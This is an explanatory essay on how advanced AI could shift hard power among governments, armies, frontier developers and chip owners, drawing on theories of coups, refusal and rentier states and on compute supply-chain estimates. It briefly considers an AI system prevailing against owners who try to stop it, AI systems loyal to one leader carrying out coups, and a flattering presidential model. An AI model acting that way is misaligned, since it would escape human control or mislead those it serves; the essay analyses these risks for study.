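# Who would hold hard power in a world of many advanced AI systems

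## What hard power is and who could hold it

Hard power is the ability to compel others by force, or by giving or withholding material things they depend on. Armies and police forces are its most obvious sources, but a state that controls its neighbour's gas supply also has some, as does a company that makes software a navy needs to sail its ships. Governments have held most hard power in modern times. Artificial intelligence (AI) could change that, because private companies build many of the most capable systems, other companies often own the computers those systems run on, and armed forces have begun to rely on both.

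As of December 2026, AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. The change has been quick. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026), which drew on evidence up to late 2025, still listed multi-day projects and mathematics needing novel insight among the things AI could not do. The question of who would hold hard power matters most if AI systems come to outperform humans at military and economic work generally, which has not happened yet.

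### Force, payment and obedience

The American political scientist Joseph Nye contrasted hard power with "soft power", a term he coined in the late 1980s. In *Soft Power* (2004), a talk on his book of the same name, Nye described three ways to get others to do what one wants: threaten them with sticks, pay them with carrots, or attract them so that they want the same thing. The abstract of the book, Nye's *Soft Power* (2005), defines hard power as the ability to coerce, which comes from military or economic might. His last article, *The Future of American Soft Power* (Social Europe, 2025), also counts payment as hard power. This broader definition suits AI better because suppliers of chips and software seldom threaten violence. However, payment compels the other side only if they cannot comfortably do without it.

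Attraction still affects what force can achieve. Before the Iraq war of 2003, the United States wanted to send its Fourth Infantry Division across Turkey and into Iraq from the north. The Turkish parliament had no hope of beating the division in battle, but it refused passage because, as Nye tells it, the United States had become so unpopular. The division was as strong as before, but it had to go around by sea and arrived late.

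The German sociologist Max Weber defined power more broadly in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922), as the probability that someone can "carry out his own will despite resistance", whatever that probability rests on. Someone who gets their way only while nobody objects may therefore have very little power. Stead and Hobbs adapt Weber's definition in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, where power means an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including when others resist.

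Weber distinguished power from authority, which he defined as the probability that a particular group of people will obey a particular command. A big bank that can force other banks into a cartel has power over them, but it has authority only if they carry out its orders because they are orders, whatever their content. He conceded that the transition is gradual, with many steps between ordinary debt and debt slavery. A chip supplier that can dictate its prices has the same kind of power as the big bank, which would not by itself lead its customers' soldiers to take instructions from it.

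*Politics as a Vocation* (Weber, 1919) defines a state as a body of people that successfully claims to be the only rightful user of force in its territory. Bandits and rebels use force too, but other people and institutions have a right to it only as far as the state permits. To rule this way, a state needs a staff that obeys and the material goods that violence requires. In some older states, the ruler's followers owned those goods, so he had to share his rule with them. The modern state grew as monarchs expropriated these private holders, until soldiers and officials worked with equipment that belonged to the state. An army that rents its AI from a company partly returns to the older arrangement, because a private holder again owns some of the equipment it uses.

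The sociologist Michael Mann divided power by the kind of organisation that produces it. Domhoff, in *The Four Networks Theory of Power*, summarises his four sources:

- Ideological power comes from organisations concerned with meaning, norms and ritual, such as churches.
- Economic power comes from extracting, transforming, distributing and consuming the things people need.
- Military power is organised physical violence.
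- Political power is the regulation of a territory by a state.

Hard power includes military power and much of economic and political power. An essay in Hall and Schroeder's *An Anatomy of Power* calls the separation of military from political power the most distinctive part of the model, and Domhoff gives the historical reasons for separating them. The earliest states had little or no military capability. Most later states did not control every armed force on the territory they claimed, and some armies made conquests that no state directed. Even an army that officially answers to the state is usually a separate institution, which is why generals can overthrow governments.

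One source of power can also turn into another, and new weapons can speed this up. Between 1302 and 1315, infantry with spears in close formation defeated mounted nobles in a series of battles. Nobles who had dominated the peasantry with their own arms then had to rely on the state for a standing army. Later, artillery that could destroy castles added to the advantage of states with large forces.

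Any weapon or machine raises five separate questions: who owns it, who has the legal right to command it, who can operate it, who can switch it off, and whose orders are obeyed. An army may own a military drone, for example, while the law gives the right to command it to a defence minister who cannot operate it. A trained crew or software can operate it. The firm that supplies its data link may be able to switch it off but not steer it. The minister's order has an effect only if the crew or the software acts on it. In a settled country nobody needs to notice these differences, because the crew obeys the minister and the firm keeps the link open. They matter in a coup or a dispute with a supplier.

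### What it takes to build and run an AI system

Compute is the chips and data centres that train and run AI systems. A modern AI model is a network of connected nodes, and its weights are the numbers that set the strength of those connections. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly as the model processes examples. The first stage of training uses the most compute, taking weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

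Inference is the process of running a trained model on an input to produce an output. Running one copy takes far less compute than training the model did, though an army or an economy that ran on AI would need a great many copies. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model without training it. Many leading developers therefore keep their weights private and sell access over a network. Others release open-weight models, which anyone may download and the developer cannot recall.

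An aligned AI system pursues the goals its developers and users intend, and a misaligned one pursues other goals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the intentions that count may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. This choice matters a good deal for the use of force, because a system that carries out a general's order to arrest the parliament is aligned with the general even if it is not aligned with society.

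### The candidates

Frontier developers, the companies or state projects that build the most capable models, hold the weights. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) describes how a commercial supplier can shape what an army does without commanding it. The supplier can write restrictions into the model or the contract, change the model's behaviour through an update, raise the price, or limit or suspend access. If only the supplier can see why the model refused a request, the army may be unable to work out what happened, and over the years its officers may come to plan around whatever the product allows. The paper is conceptual and promotes a design of its own, in which the state owns the software that assigns tasks and authorises action while the models stay replaceable. These forms of influence are plausible whether or not the design is sound, but most of them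 become weak once the army can change suppliers quickly.

Chip owners, mainly large cloud companies, can refuse to run a model no matter who developed it. A few of them control most of the world's AI compute. They are vulnerable because their data centres are large, cannot be moved, and stand on some government's land.

Governments have the police, the courts and usually the army. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that governments have taken authority over the national security uses of every technology that materially changed state power, whether it began in public or private hands, and that they will do the same with AI. This claim is about strategic applications and doesn't require anyone to own the mathematics. The precedents may be weaker than they look because, as the paper acknowledges, model weights can be sent around the world within hours, unlike nuclear capability.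 A government might gain control over all its contractors and still face people abroad who have a copy of the weights.

Governments and companies are groups, and a leader may want to act without the rest of the group. Stead and Hobbs point out that heads of state have had to rely on military leaders, intelligence services and senior officials, and that company heads have had to rely on boards and executives. AI systems loyal to one person could reduce that reliance.

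The AI systems themselves are the remaining candidate. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) treats some advanced systems as a fourth actor in society, beside people, the state and enterprises. This label describes what the systems do and does not imply consciousness or personhood. The paper's examples include systems that screen job applicants, decide on loans and execute trades with minimal human involvement. These systems have large effects, but they do not meet Weber's test of prevailing despite resistance, because their owners can replace them, as a bank can replace its loan software. An AI system would hold hard power only if it could still prevail when its owners tried to stop it.

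How concentrated hard power is depends on how few people have to agree before someone can use decisive force, meaning force that everyone else together cannot stop. Call a group *G* sufficient if its members can use such force even when everybody outside it refuses to help and does what they can to resist. The measure is then the size of the smallest sufficient group:

*k* = min { |*G*| : *G* is sufficient }

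The smaller *k* is, the more concentrated the power. If a president needs 20,000 soldiers to hold the capital, *k* is 20,001, even though one person commands them all. If the president and two technicians can direct an automated force of the same strength, *k* is 3. Shareholders in the company that made the machines do not count toward *k*, and neither does a parliament whose consent the law requires but whose refusal would not stop the machines.

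The count doesn't show how replaceable each person is. If any 20,000 soldiers out of 100,000 are enough, no single soldier is needed, and refusal works only if more than 80,000 refuse at once. The count also measures only what a group could do at one moment. Stead and Hobbs use the term "extreme concentration" only for cases in which a small group actually disempowers most people and makes the result hard to reverse.

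### Four owners and four orders

Suppose a cloud company owns the chips, a developer holds the weights of the model that runs on them, an army owns drones that the model guides, and a government rules the territory. Strikers have occupied the main port. The government orders the drones to clear it. The generals, who distrust the government, order the drones to stay over the capital. The developer forbids any use of its model against civilians, and the cloud company, afraid of reprisals, tells its engineers to suspend the army's account. Wei and Shu describe means of control like these but give no timings, so the outcomes below are inferences from this scenario.

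In the first hour, nearly everything depends on where the model runs. If each drone carries a copy of the weights on its own chips and army crews hold the controls, the generals prevail, even if the developer announces a ban and the cloud company closes the account. If the drones depend on a model in the data centre, the cloud company can ground them within minutes, and so can the developer if its staff control access to the model. Neither can redirect the drones unless it can also change the instructions they receive. Grounding the drones creates a standstill, which helps the strikers, who own none of the equipment. The generals could get around the shutdown if their crews can still fly the drones by hand. The government has the law on its side, but in that hour it has to rely on whatever nearby police or soldiers are willing to do.

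Within a month, the government can dismiss the generals, arrest executives and send police to the data centre, and the generals can send soldiers there. The cloud company's legal ownership of the building will not keep either of them out. The outcome then depends on whom the police and soldiers obey, which in most countries favours the government. Whoever takes the building may still be unable to use the model, because encrypted weights are useless without the keys and the engineers may refuse to work. The government could load a rival's model or an open-weight one instead, but how quickly it can do so depends on preparations made before the dispute. Wei and Shu want military buyers to ask in advance whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy or withdrew. If the data centre is abroad, the government's police cannot reach it, and a second government becomes involved.

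Over a year, supplies matter more. Drones need spare parts, soldiers need pay, chips wear out, and an old model falls behind newer ones. A government that collects taxes and can buy these things will probably outlast both its generals and its domestic companies, and it can insist on holding the keys under the next contract. A government that imports its chips may defeat the company at home but still depend on another overseas. Soft power also has time to work. Nye thought hard power usually wins in the short term while soft power often prevails in the long run. If a government cleared the port by force, dockers elsewhere may stop work and recruits may stay away.

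If one armed force disobeys the government, recovering after the first hour depends on having a second force to send, made up of human police and soldiers. If machines had replaced those people, and ran on the same model in the same data centre as the first force, the government would have no other force to send. Whoever the machines obeyed in the first hour could still be in control a month later. They could still be in control a year later if machines also mined the metals, made the chips and repaired the drones.

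## Why rulers have needed many people, and what automation changes

In the imagined port dispute, the government could recover from the generals' disobedience because other police and soldiers were still willing to carry out its orders. Several writers on AI have built a general argument on this kind of dependence:

1. Rulers depend on soldiers, officials and taxpaying workers.
2. Those people can refuse to cooperate.
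3. The chance that they will refuse restrains what rulers do.
4. Advanced AI can replace them.
5. The restraint therefore weakens.

The argument applies to dictators as well as elected governments. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out that even a totalitarian state has to recruit people for its security forces. If it does too much harm to the part of the population those recruits come from, they may overthrow it or stand by while somebody else does. However, soldiers, officials and workers refuse in different ways, and the evidence that refusal restrains rulers is stronger for some of these groups than for others.

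### Soldiers and coups

Coups show what soldiers do when they have to choose whom to obey. *Seizing Power* (2014), by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, draws on data he compiled on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and on 300 hours of interviews with participants. About half the attempts failed.

Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, which he defines as a situation in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first*). Earlier scholars had treated coups as battles, which the stronger and quicker side wins, or as a kind of election, in which officers back the side they prefer. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, reports that most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed gave their own politics little weight. They wanted to be on the winning side,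 and they felt responsible for their soldiers' lives. A general's coup succeeds more often than a captain's because a general can more easily convince everyone else that the outcome is already decided.

The Soviet coup of August 1991 is the best case for the claim that people in power are restrained by the possibility that their troops will refuse orders. The plotters had the high command's support and far more force than the supporters of Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president. Yeltsin's side spread largely false reports that officers and soldiers were deserting the plotters in great numbers. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would not obey, and at the last moment they called off the attack on the parliament. The coup collapsed soon afterwards.

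Singh's theory also complicates the claim that rulers need many people. A coup needs only a few people to act, provided that the rest stand aside. The careers charity 80,000 Hours notes in *Extreme power concentration* that a few battalions have sometimes taken a country by persuading other forces not to intervene. Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, models coups as a coordination problem among elites, in which a person's weight comes from arms, command and closeness to the centre, and numbers add nothing. In that model, plotters strike as soon as their chances justify the risk of execution. The success rate of about one half would then reflect how much risk plotters accept, and would be a poor measure of how loyal armies are.

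Singh's evidence is limited, since seven of his eight case studies come from Ghana and his data exclude everything before 1950. Orbach thinks Singh underrates ideology and civilians. In Tokyo in 1936, the army turned on rebel officers after the emperor, whom both sides regarded as divine, ordered it to suppress their uprising. In Turkey in 2016, rebels seized a main television station, but President Erdogan reached the public through an aide's phone and angry crowds surrounded the rebels' tanks. Crowds can stop a tank only if its crew is unwilling to drive over them, so even this civilian success depended on soldiers.

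Soldiers' ability to disobey can protect a country from a tyrant, but it also allows them to overthrow a parliament. By Singh's count, 80% of countries in sub-Saharan Africa and 67% in Latin America had at least one coup attempt between 1950 and 2000. An army of machines that never disobeyed would prevent coups by captains and colonels, which is a real benefit, but the danger would then come from whoever controlled the machines.

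### The arithmetic of refusal

Suppose a ruler orders the arrest of the opposition, and the order needs all of 20 commanders. Each of them refuses with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. The probability that all of them comply is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

or about 12%. If one controller directs an automated force that can do the same job, and that person is just as likely to refuse as each commander was, the order goes through 90% of the time. If the ruler is the controller, even the remaining 10% disappears.

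The result depends heavily on the ruler needing every commander. If any 15 of the 20 are enough, the order succeeds about 99% of the time, even though each commander is as likely to refuse as before. A ruler who can quickly replace people who refuse therefore has little to fear from scattered refusals.

This protection also depends on the commanders deciding independently, which they don't do in Singh's theory. If all 20 wait to see whether the head of the army has complied and then do the same, each still refuses 10% of the time, but they all refuse together. The order then succeeds 90% of the time, and 20 commanders give no more protection than one. The effect is less extreme if the ruler asks them one at a time, in the open. If the first has a 10% chance of refusing and each compliance halves the chance that the next will refuse, all 20 comply about 81% of the time.

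A simple model shows why officers copy each other. Let *q* be the probability, in one officer's estimate, that enough others will refuse for the order to fail. Refusing when the order succeeds brings a punishment of size *P*. Complying when it fails brings a penalty of size *C*, such as a trial under the next government. An officer who considers only these two costs refuses if (1 − *q*)*P* is less than *qC*, which means

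*q* > *P* / (*P* + *C*)

If the punishment for refusing is five times as bad as the penalty for complying, the officer needs to be more than 83% sure that the order will fail before refusing. Twenty officers who all detest an order may carry it out because each expects the other 19 to. In the same model, news that pushes *q* over the threshold can make all of them refuse at once. Officers who watch each other are less likely to block any one order than officers who decide alone, but they are far more likely to desert a ruler together, as the Soviet plotters feared theirs would.

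Automation therefore changes less on an ordinary day than the fall from 20 commanders to one controller suggests, since most officers would have obeyed anyway. It matters more on the rare day when they would have changed sides together, because machines don't switch to the likely winner unless somebody has designed them to.

### Mass armies and costly weapons

Rulers who need soldiers may have to give the population something in return. Kulveit and colleagues, following the sociologist Charles Tilly, argue that the need for motivated armies and educated workers pushed states to build schools and extend political rights. The economists Alesina, Reich and Riboni make a similar argument about conscription, which spread from the late 18th century, in an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017). In their account, elites began to provide public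 goods and took less for themselves to get people to fight. They also used nation-building to persuade conscripts and make the population more alike.

Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, argue that technology explains the size of armies. Using data on 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000, they find that railways made it possible to field and supply mass armies in the 19th century, and that precise long-range weapons made such armies less desirable in the late 20th. They find little sign that the French Revolution was a turning point in how many men states mobilised.

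These findings concern the size of armies, and the evidence linking large armies to the vote is weaker. Some extensions of the vote did coincide with conscription. Britain gave nearly all adult men the vote in 1918, after conscripting millions, and the United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting men of that age for Vietnam. But Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union raised enormous conscript armies without free elections. Mass armies also lost their value in the same decades that democracy spread. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* describes a wave of democratic transitions in the 1980s and 1990s that ended many military regimes. If mass armies had been the main support of democracy, one would expect democracy to have declined in that period. States still needed workers and taxpayers then, so the general argument can still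 hold, but only if it relies more on workers than on soldiers.

In his October 1945 essay *You and the Atom Bomb*, George Orwell proposed a general rule, though he expected exceptions: ages tend to be despotic when the dominant weapon is expensive, and when it is cheap and simple, "the common people have a chance". He counted muskets and rifles as democratic weapons, and tanks, battleships and bombing planes as tyrannical ones. He feared that the atomic bomb would leave the world divided among two or three super-states, and might rob exploited peoples of all power to revolt.

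He was half right. Two superpowers did dominate the next four decades without fighting each other directly. But most colonies became independent, and lightly armed fighters outlasted nuclear powers in Vietnam and Afghanistan.

Orwell's rule also ignores how many people it takes to operate a weapon. In 1918 sailors on German battleships, among the most expensive weapons of their time, refused to put to sea for a last battle, and their mutiny grew into the revolution that ended the monarchy. Price limits who can own a weapon, but an owner who needs a crew is also limited by what the crew is willing to do. An autonomous drone may be as cheap as the weapons Orwell considered democratic and need no crew. Such drones would help rebels who could buy a few hundred, but they would also let a government send out 100,000 without having to persuade 100,000 soldiers to fight.

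### Officials

Most officials are unarmed, but a ruler needs them to pay soldiers, sign warrants and keep tax records. Officials who oppose an order seldom have to refuse it outright, because they can delay it or interpret it narrowly. Harry Truman predicted that Eisenhower, a general used to being obeyed, would sit in the Oval Office and say "Do this! Do that!" and that nothing would happen.

In *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department attorney, uses Truman's remark to explain what AI might change. Under the "unitary executive" theory of the American constitution, the president must control everything the executive branch does. This has never been practical, because one person cannot supervise nearly three million employees in some 400 agencies. Rozenshtein thinks AI could make it practical. Developers would train a model on the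 president's speeches, orders and posts, and agencies would route every memo and recommendation through it. The model would supply a presidential opinion even on subjects the president had never considered, such as wetland permits or organic labels. Staff would check a sample of its decisions with the president to keep it accurate.

Rozenshtein says existing tools can do this, and gives an early example. In 2025 the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency used Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering deferred resignation. It later used AI to judge whether their jobs were essential, based on their accounts of a week's work. The same method could search their messages for dissent, and Meta could not prevent this because the weights are public.

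This kind of monitoring could make officials less likely to refuse orders, even if none of them are replaced. In the model of the hesitant officer, it raises *P*, because a ruler can find and punish officials who stall. It may also lower *q*, because officials who know that software reads their messages will not share their doubts with each other. AI could therefore weaken restraint by monitoring officials as well as by replacing them, and the monitoring could come much earlier.

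Replacing officials with AI agents would go further. Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* lists reasons why officials resist unlawful orders: the law protects them from punishment if they refuse, a later president could prosecute them if they comply, and they have moral commitments of their own. By default an AI agent would have none of these reasons, and its developers would probably train it to obey, though they could also train it to refuse unlawful orders.

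In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, a reply to Rozenshtein, the army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) expects the larger effect at the top of government. Agencies would send their information to a single model that advises the president, with a separate agent for each department or function. A president with such a model might need fewer advisers, and so face fewer people who can object. DiNapoli also warns that a flattering model could become an echo chamber. The president would then have more control over the staff but a poorer idea of what was happening.

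The law has moved towards Rozenshtein's scenario since the lecture. In 2026 the Supreme Court applied the unitary executive theory in *Trump v. Slaughter*, with an exception for the Federal Reserve. In *Caleb Nelson on Slaughter and the "Dictatorial Presidency"* (2026), an interview by Jack Goldsmith, the law professor Caleb Nelson sees particular dangers in the ruling for the civil service. Slow officials can obstruct an unlawful policy, but they can just as easily obstruct a lawful one that voters chose. Rozenshtein wants to preserve some of this friction but still thinks government should use AI.

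### Workers, taxes and oil

Kulveit and colleagues make the broadest version of the argument. They observe that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that this will continue. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying to, because the systems can't run without human labour and thought. If AI does the work instead, both kinds of influence shrink. AI systems may also become very good at producing whatever harmful results a market or a state already rewards. The damage then spreads from one system to another, as when companies that have grown rich from automation spend money on changing laws and opinions in their favour. If all the systems drift the same way, people end up unable to command resources or affect what happens to them, even if no AI system ever plans a takeover.

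Workers have received around 60% of American national income for about a century. If AI did most of the work, that money would go to the owners of AI and other capital, and governments would have to tax those owners instead of workers. 80,000 Hours argues that this would also weaken governments' incentive to look after their citizens. Healthier and happier citizens currently produce more, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel, so even a government that doesn't care about them gains by looking after them.

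Oil states are the closest comparison. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government lives mainly on outside income such as oil revenue. Such a government has less need to tax its citizens, which gives them less influence over it, and it can use the money to keep the army and the leading families loyal. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine named their 2025 series of essays *The Intelligence Curse* after this problem, known as the resource curse. They argue that states and companies will lose their incentive to invest in people once AI can do the work.

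The argument is weakest where it infers that people who are no longer needed will lose their power. Kulveit and colleagues believe that the system's need for people may matter more than elections do, and that we overlook this need because it has always been there. For the same reason, nobody has been able to test the claim directly. Pensioners are a partial counterexample. Most do not work or fight, yet in many democracies they have protected their incomes very well by voting. But they live among workers who expect to grow old and who would object if the state abandoned their parents. A country where almost nobody worked would not have that group.

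### Objections

Soldiers have often carried out unlawful orders. At My Lai in 1968, American troops killed several hundred Vietnamese villagers. In Beijing in 1989, a Chinese general refused to lead his army against the protesters, but other officers led it in. An estimate of a 10% chance that each commander refuses may be far too high for a disciplined force. If the chance is 1% and each decides independently, all 20 commanders comply 82% of the time.

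But people who obey orders can still expose them. Lawfare lists My Lai and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib among the scandals that became public only because insiders spoke up. Exposure takes only one person, so it becomes more likely as more people take part, even if nobody refuses. If 100 people take part in a crime and each independently has a 2% chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one does is 87%. With five people, it is about 10%. Fear of exposure may restrain rulers more reliably than fear of refusal. Automation would reduce the fear of exposure too, because government systems would be built to keep secrets.

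Some oil states are democracies. Norway, the usual example, was a stable democracy long before it found oil in 1969, and it still taxes wages. Political scientists disagree about how much oil harms democracy, and one reading of the Norwegian case is that oil income mainly strengthens whatever institutions a country already has. If income from AI has the same effect, that would be good for today's democracies. But oil states still need human soldiers and police, so a fully automated state would depend on its people even less than they do. However, governments control the land their oil lies under, while the profits from AI go first to companies, which a government has to be strong enough to tax.

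Voters could also secure their share by law while their work is still valuable, for instance through a guaranteed income or public ownership of shares in AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues object that redistribution moves the problem to the state, because people who live on government payments depend on a government that no longer depends on them economically. This objection is strongest against payments that a government can stop at will. It is weaker against property that citizens hold themselves, though they would still need courts to recognise their ownership and police willing to enforce the courts' rulings. Voters who wanted a lasting share would therefore have to settle who commands the police and the army as well as who receives the money.

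Automation may also remain partial for a long time. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which AI researchers gave even odds of AI being able to do every human task by 2047, but of automating every occupation only by 2116. The 69-year gap between the answers to such similar questions suggests that neither date deserves much trust, and AI has progressed very quickly since the survey. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of *Gradual Disempowerment* and a related paper, notes that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while people still did a third of jobs, those workers could still strike.

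A ruler doesn't have to replace everyone, though. In the example with independent commanders, cutting the number needed from 20 to 10 raises the chance that all comply from 12% to 35%, and cutting it to five raises it to 59%. But the people who remain may be harder to replace. A few hundred technicians who maintain an automated army, for example, would be harder to replace than ordinary soldiers are now, so each would have more leverage.

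The order in which machines replace people matters for the same reason. If machines replace workers first, the government will still rely on human soldiers whose relatives have lost their wages, and it will have to keep those soldiers content. If machines replace soldiers and police first, workers can still shut the ports and power stations, but the force sent to reopen them will have no humans who could refuse to fire.

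## Who owns, rents and can cut off computing power

An AI system that replaces a soldier or a worker needs chips to run. If most of a country's work depended on such systems, whoever could switch off their chips could stop the economy, much as a general strike can now. Several companies and governments each hold part of that ability. Some control a chokepoint, a step in a supply chain with few suppliers and no quick substitute. Others own the finished chips, the power supply or the land.

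Cutting off a buyer near the start of the computing supply chain usually works slowly and is hard to get around. A country that cannot buy the machines for making advanced chips falls further behind each year. Near the end of the chain, a company can lose access to a data centre in minutes, but it may be able to rent another.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments can control compute more easily than the other ingredients of AI. People can copy data and algorithms and send them anywhere, whereas chips are physical objects that regulators can count and owners can keep others from using. Large data centres are also hard to hide, and very few companies can make the most advanced chips. A government could therefore use compute to see who is building powerful AI, steer resources towards some projects,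 or enforce rules. Cheaper training and smuggling weaken this control, but the supply chain is still very narrow.

Many of the published figures on computing power come from Epoch AI, a research institute that bases its estimates on company accounts, customs records and financial analysts' work.

### Lithography, fabrication and memory

Chipmakers use light to print circuits onto discs of silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that use it. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has never let ASML ship one to China. A factory that already has its machines can keep printing, although it needs spare parts and servicing, so a ban on new machines mainly limits future factories. Chinese chipmakers have made advanced chips with older machines, which takes more steps and wastes more silicon. ASML depends on Zeiss in Germany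 for its mirrors, and it makes its light sources in San Diego, which gives the American government some influence over what it exports.

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes the processors in the leading AI chips and packages them, mounting each processor beside its memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the four main American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) took nearly all of TSMC's advanced packaging in late 2024 and early 2025. They still take 80–85% of it, even though TSMC has expanded. But they used only about 11% of the world's most advanced processor wafers, because phones and personal computers need those too. An AI chip designer that needs more wafers can therefore outbid phone makers, but for more packaging it has to bid mostly against other AI companies.

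TSMC stopped making chips for Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, in September 2020, after the United States extended its export rules to foreign factories that use American technology. Huawei had built up stocks, but the cutoff still hurt it within about a year. Its revenue fell by 29% in 2021, partly because it had also sold its budget phone brand. In 2023, about three years after the cutoff, Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor from a Chinese factory, a partial substitute for TSMC's chips.

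AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. The suppliers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. All three have effectively sold out, and the shortage will probably last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including the lithography machines. By the end of 2025, memory made up about two-thirds of what the four American designers spent on chip components. In such a shortage, a supplier can withhold memory from a customer without openly refusing to sell, by filling that customer's orders last.

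Governments have already used memory as a chokepoint. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped seven million memory stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, before new American export controls ended almost all such sales. A stockpile that large delays the effect of a ban but doesn't prevent it. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that its output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory.

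A ban on new chips leaves the target with the chips it already has, but its share of the world's computing power shrinks as others add more. Total AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*). The amount added each quarter has grown more slowly since 2024, by a factor of about 2.5 a year (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If the total grows at this slower rate, a country that starts with 10% of it and receives no new chips will have 4% after one year and 1.6% after two, even if none of its chips break. That would matter a great deal in a race to build the best model, but much less to an army that only wanted to keep running the models it had.

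### Who designs the chips and who owns them

Epoch AI adds up different kinds of chips by converting them into Nvidia H100-equivalents. It divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the same figure for the H100. Google's seventh-generation chip can perform about 2.3 times as many as the H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

By this measure, chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) attributes more than 13 million of them to Nvidia. Nvidia can slow a customer's growth by refusing or delaying sales, but this does not stop the chips the customer already has. Its largest customers are also reducing their dependence on it by designing their own chips. Google designs TPUs with the American firm Broadcom, and Amazon designs Trainium chips.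 Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled in one quarter of 2026 to two million H100-equivalents, equal to about half the TPU compute Google had at the end of 2025. However, a company that designs its own chips still needs TSMC and the memory makers.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns the most, with roughly a quarter of the total, equivalent to about five million Nvidia H100 chips. All five companies except Meta rent out some of their compute.

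These are estimates, because none of the five publishes a full count of its chips. Epoch AI estimates the number of chips sold from the sellers' revenue and prices, then divides the chips among buyers. Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data centre revenue, but not how much each of them buys. Epoch AI therefore relies partly on financial analysts' estimates, which it checks against each company's capital spending. It runs the calculation repeatedly with different values for the uncertain inputs and reports the median. For Google's total, nine out of ten results fall between 4.3 and 5.9 million H100-equivalents.

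That range leaves out some of the uncertainty. The unit measures peak speed, although a chip with more memory may be more useful than a faster one. The totals count chips when the seller books the revenue, which can be months before they run. Epoch AI also uses the word "own" loosely. Outside investors hold part of some data centres, and other data centres are collateral for loans, so a lender may have a claim on the chips if the borrower defaults. These problems make the exact figure of 71% less certain than it looks, but they cast little doubt on the finding that five companies own most of the compute.

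### Owning and using

The companies that build the most capable models often do not own the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five developers used for research, training and inference in December 2025, regardless of who owned it.

| Developer | Compute used (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
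|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX |

The figures vary in quality. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI worked out how many chips that would power. A separate estimate, based on what OpenAI reportedly spent on renting compute, gives a similar number, 1.64 million. The figure for Anthropic rests mainly on a memo that OpenAI wrote for investors, and OpenAI has reasons to play down a rival. For DeepMind and Meta, the main uncertainty is how their parent companies divide chips between AI research and everything else.

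The median estimates for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were running at the time if chips start operating one quarter after they are sold, which gives the five developers a 38% share. If chips take two quarters, about 12 million were running and the share is 51%. Epoch AI thinks the five probably used less than half. The remaining compute runs smaller developers' models, generates images and video, or picks the posts and advertisements that people see on social media.

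Owners can move compute between these uses. About 3.4 million of Google's H100-equivalents were probably running at the end of 2025, and DeepMind used somewhat less than half of them. If Google gave DeepMind all of them, DeepMind would have about twice as much compute as OpenAI. Google would be unlikely to do this in ordinary business, because it would have to degrade its own products and break contracts with cloud customers, including Anthropic. But it would not need to buy any more chips, and OpenAI could not respond in the same way unless the companies it rents compute from agreed.

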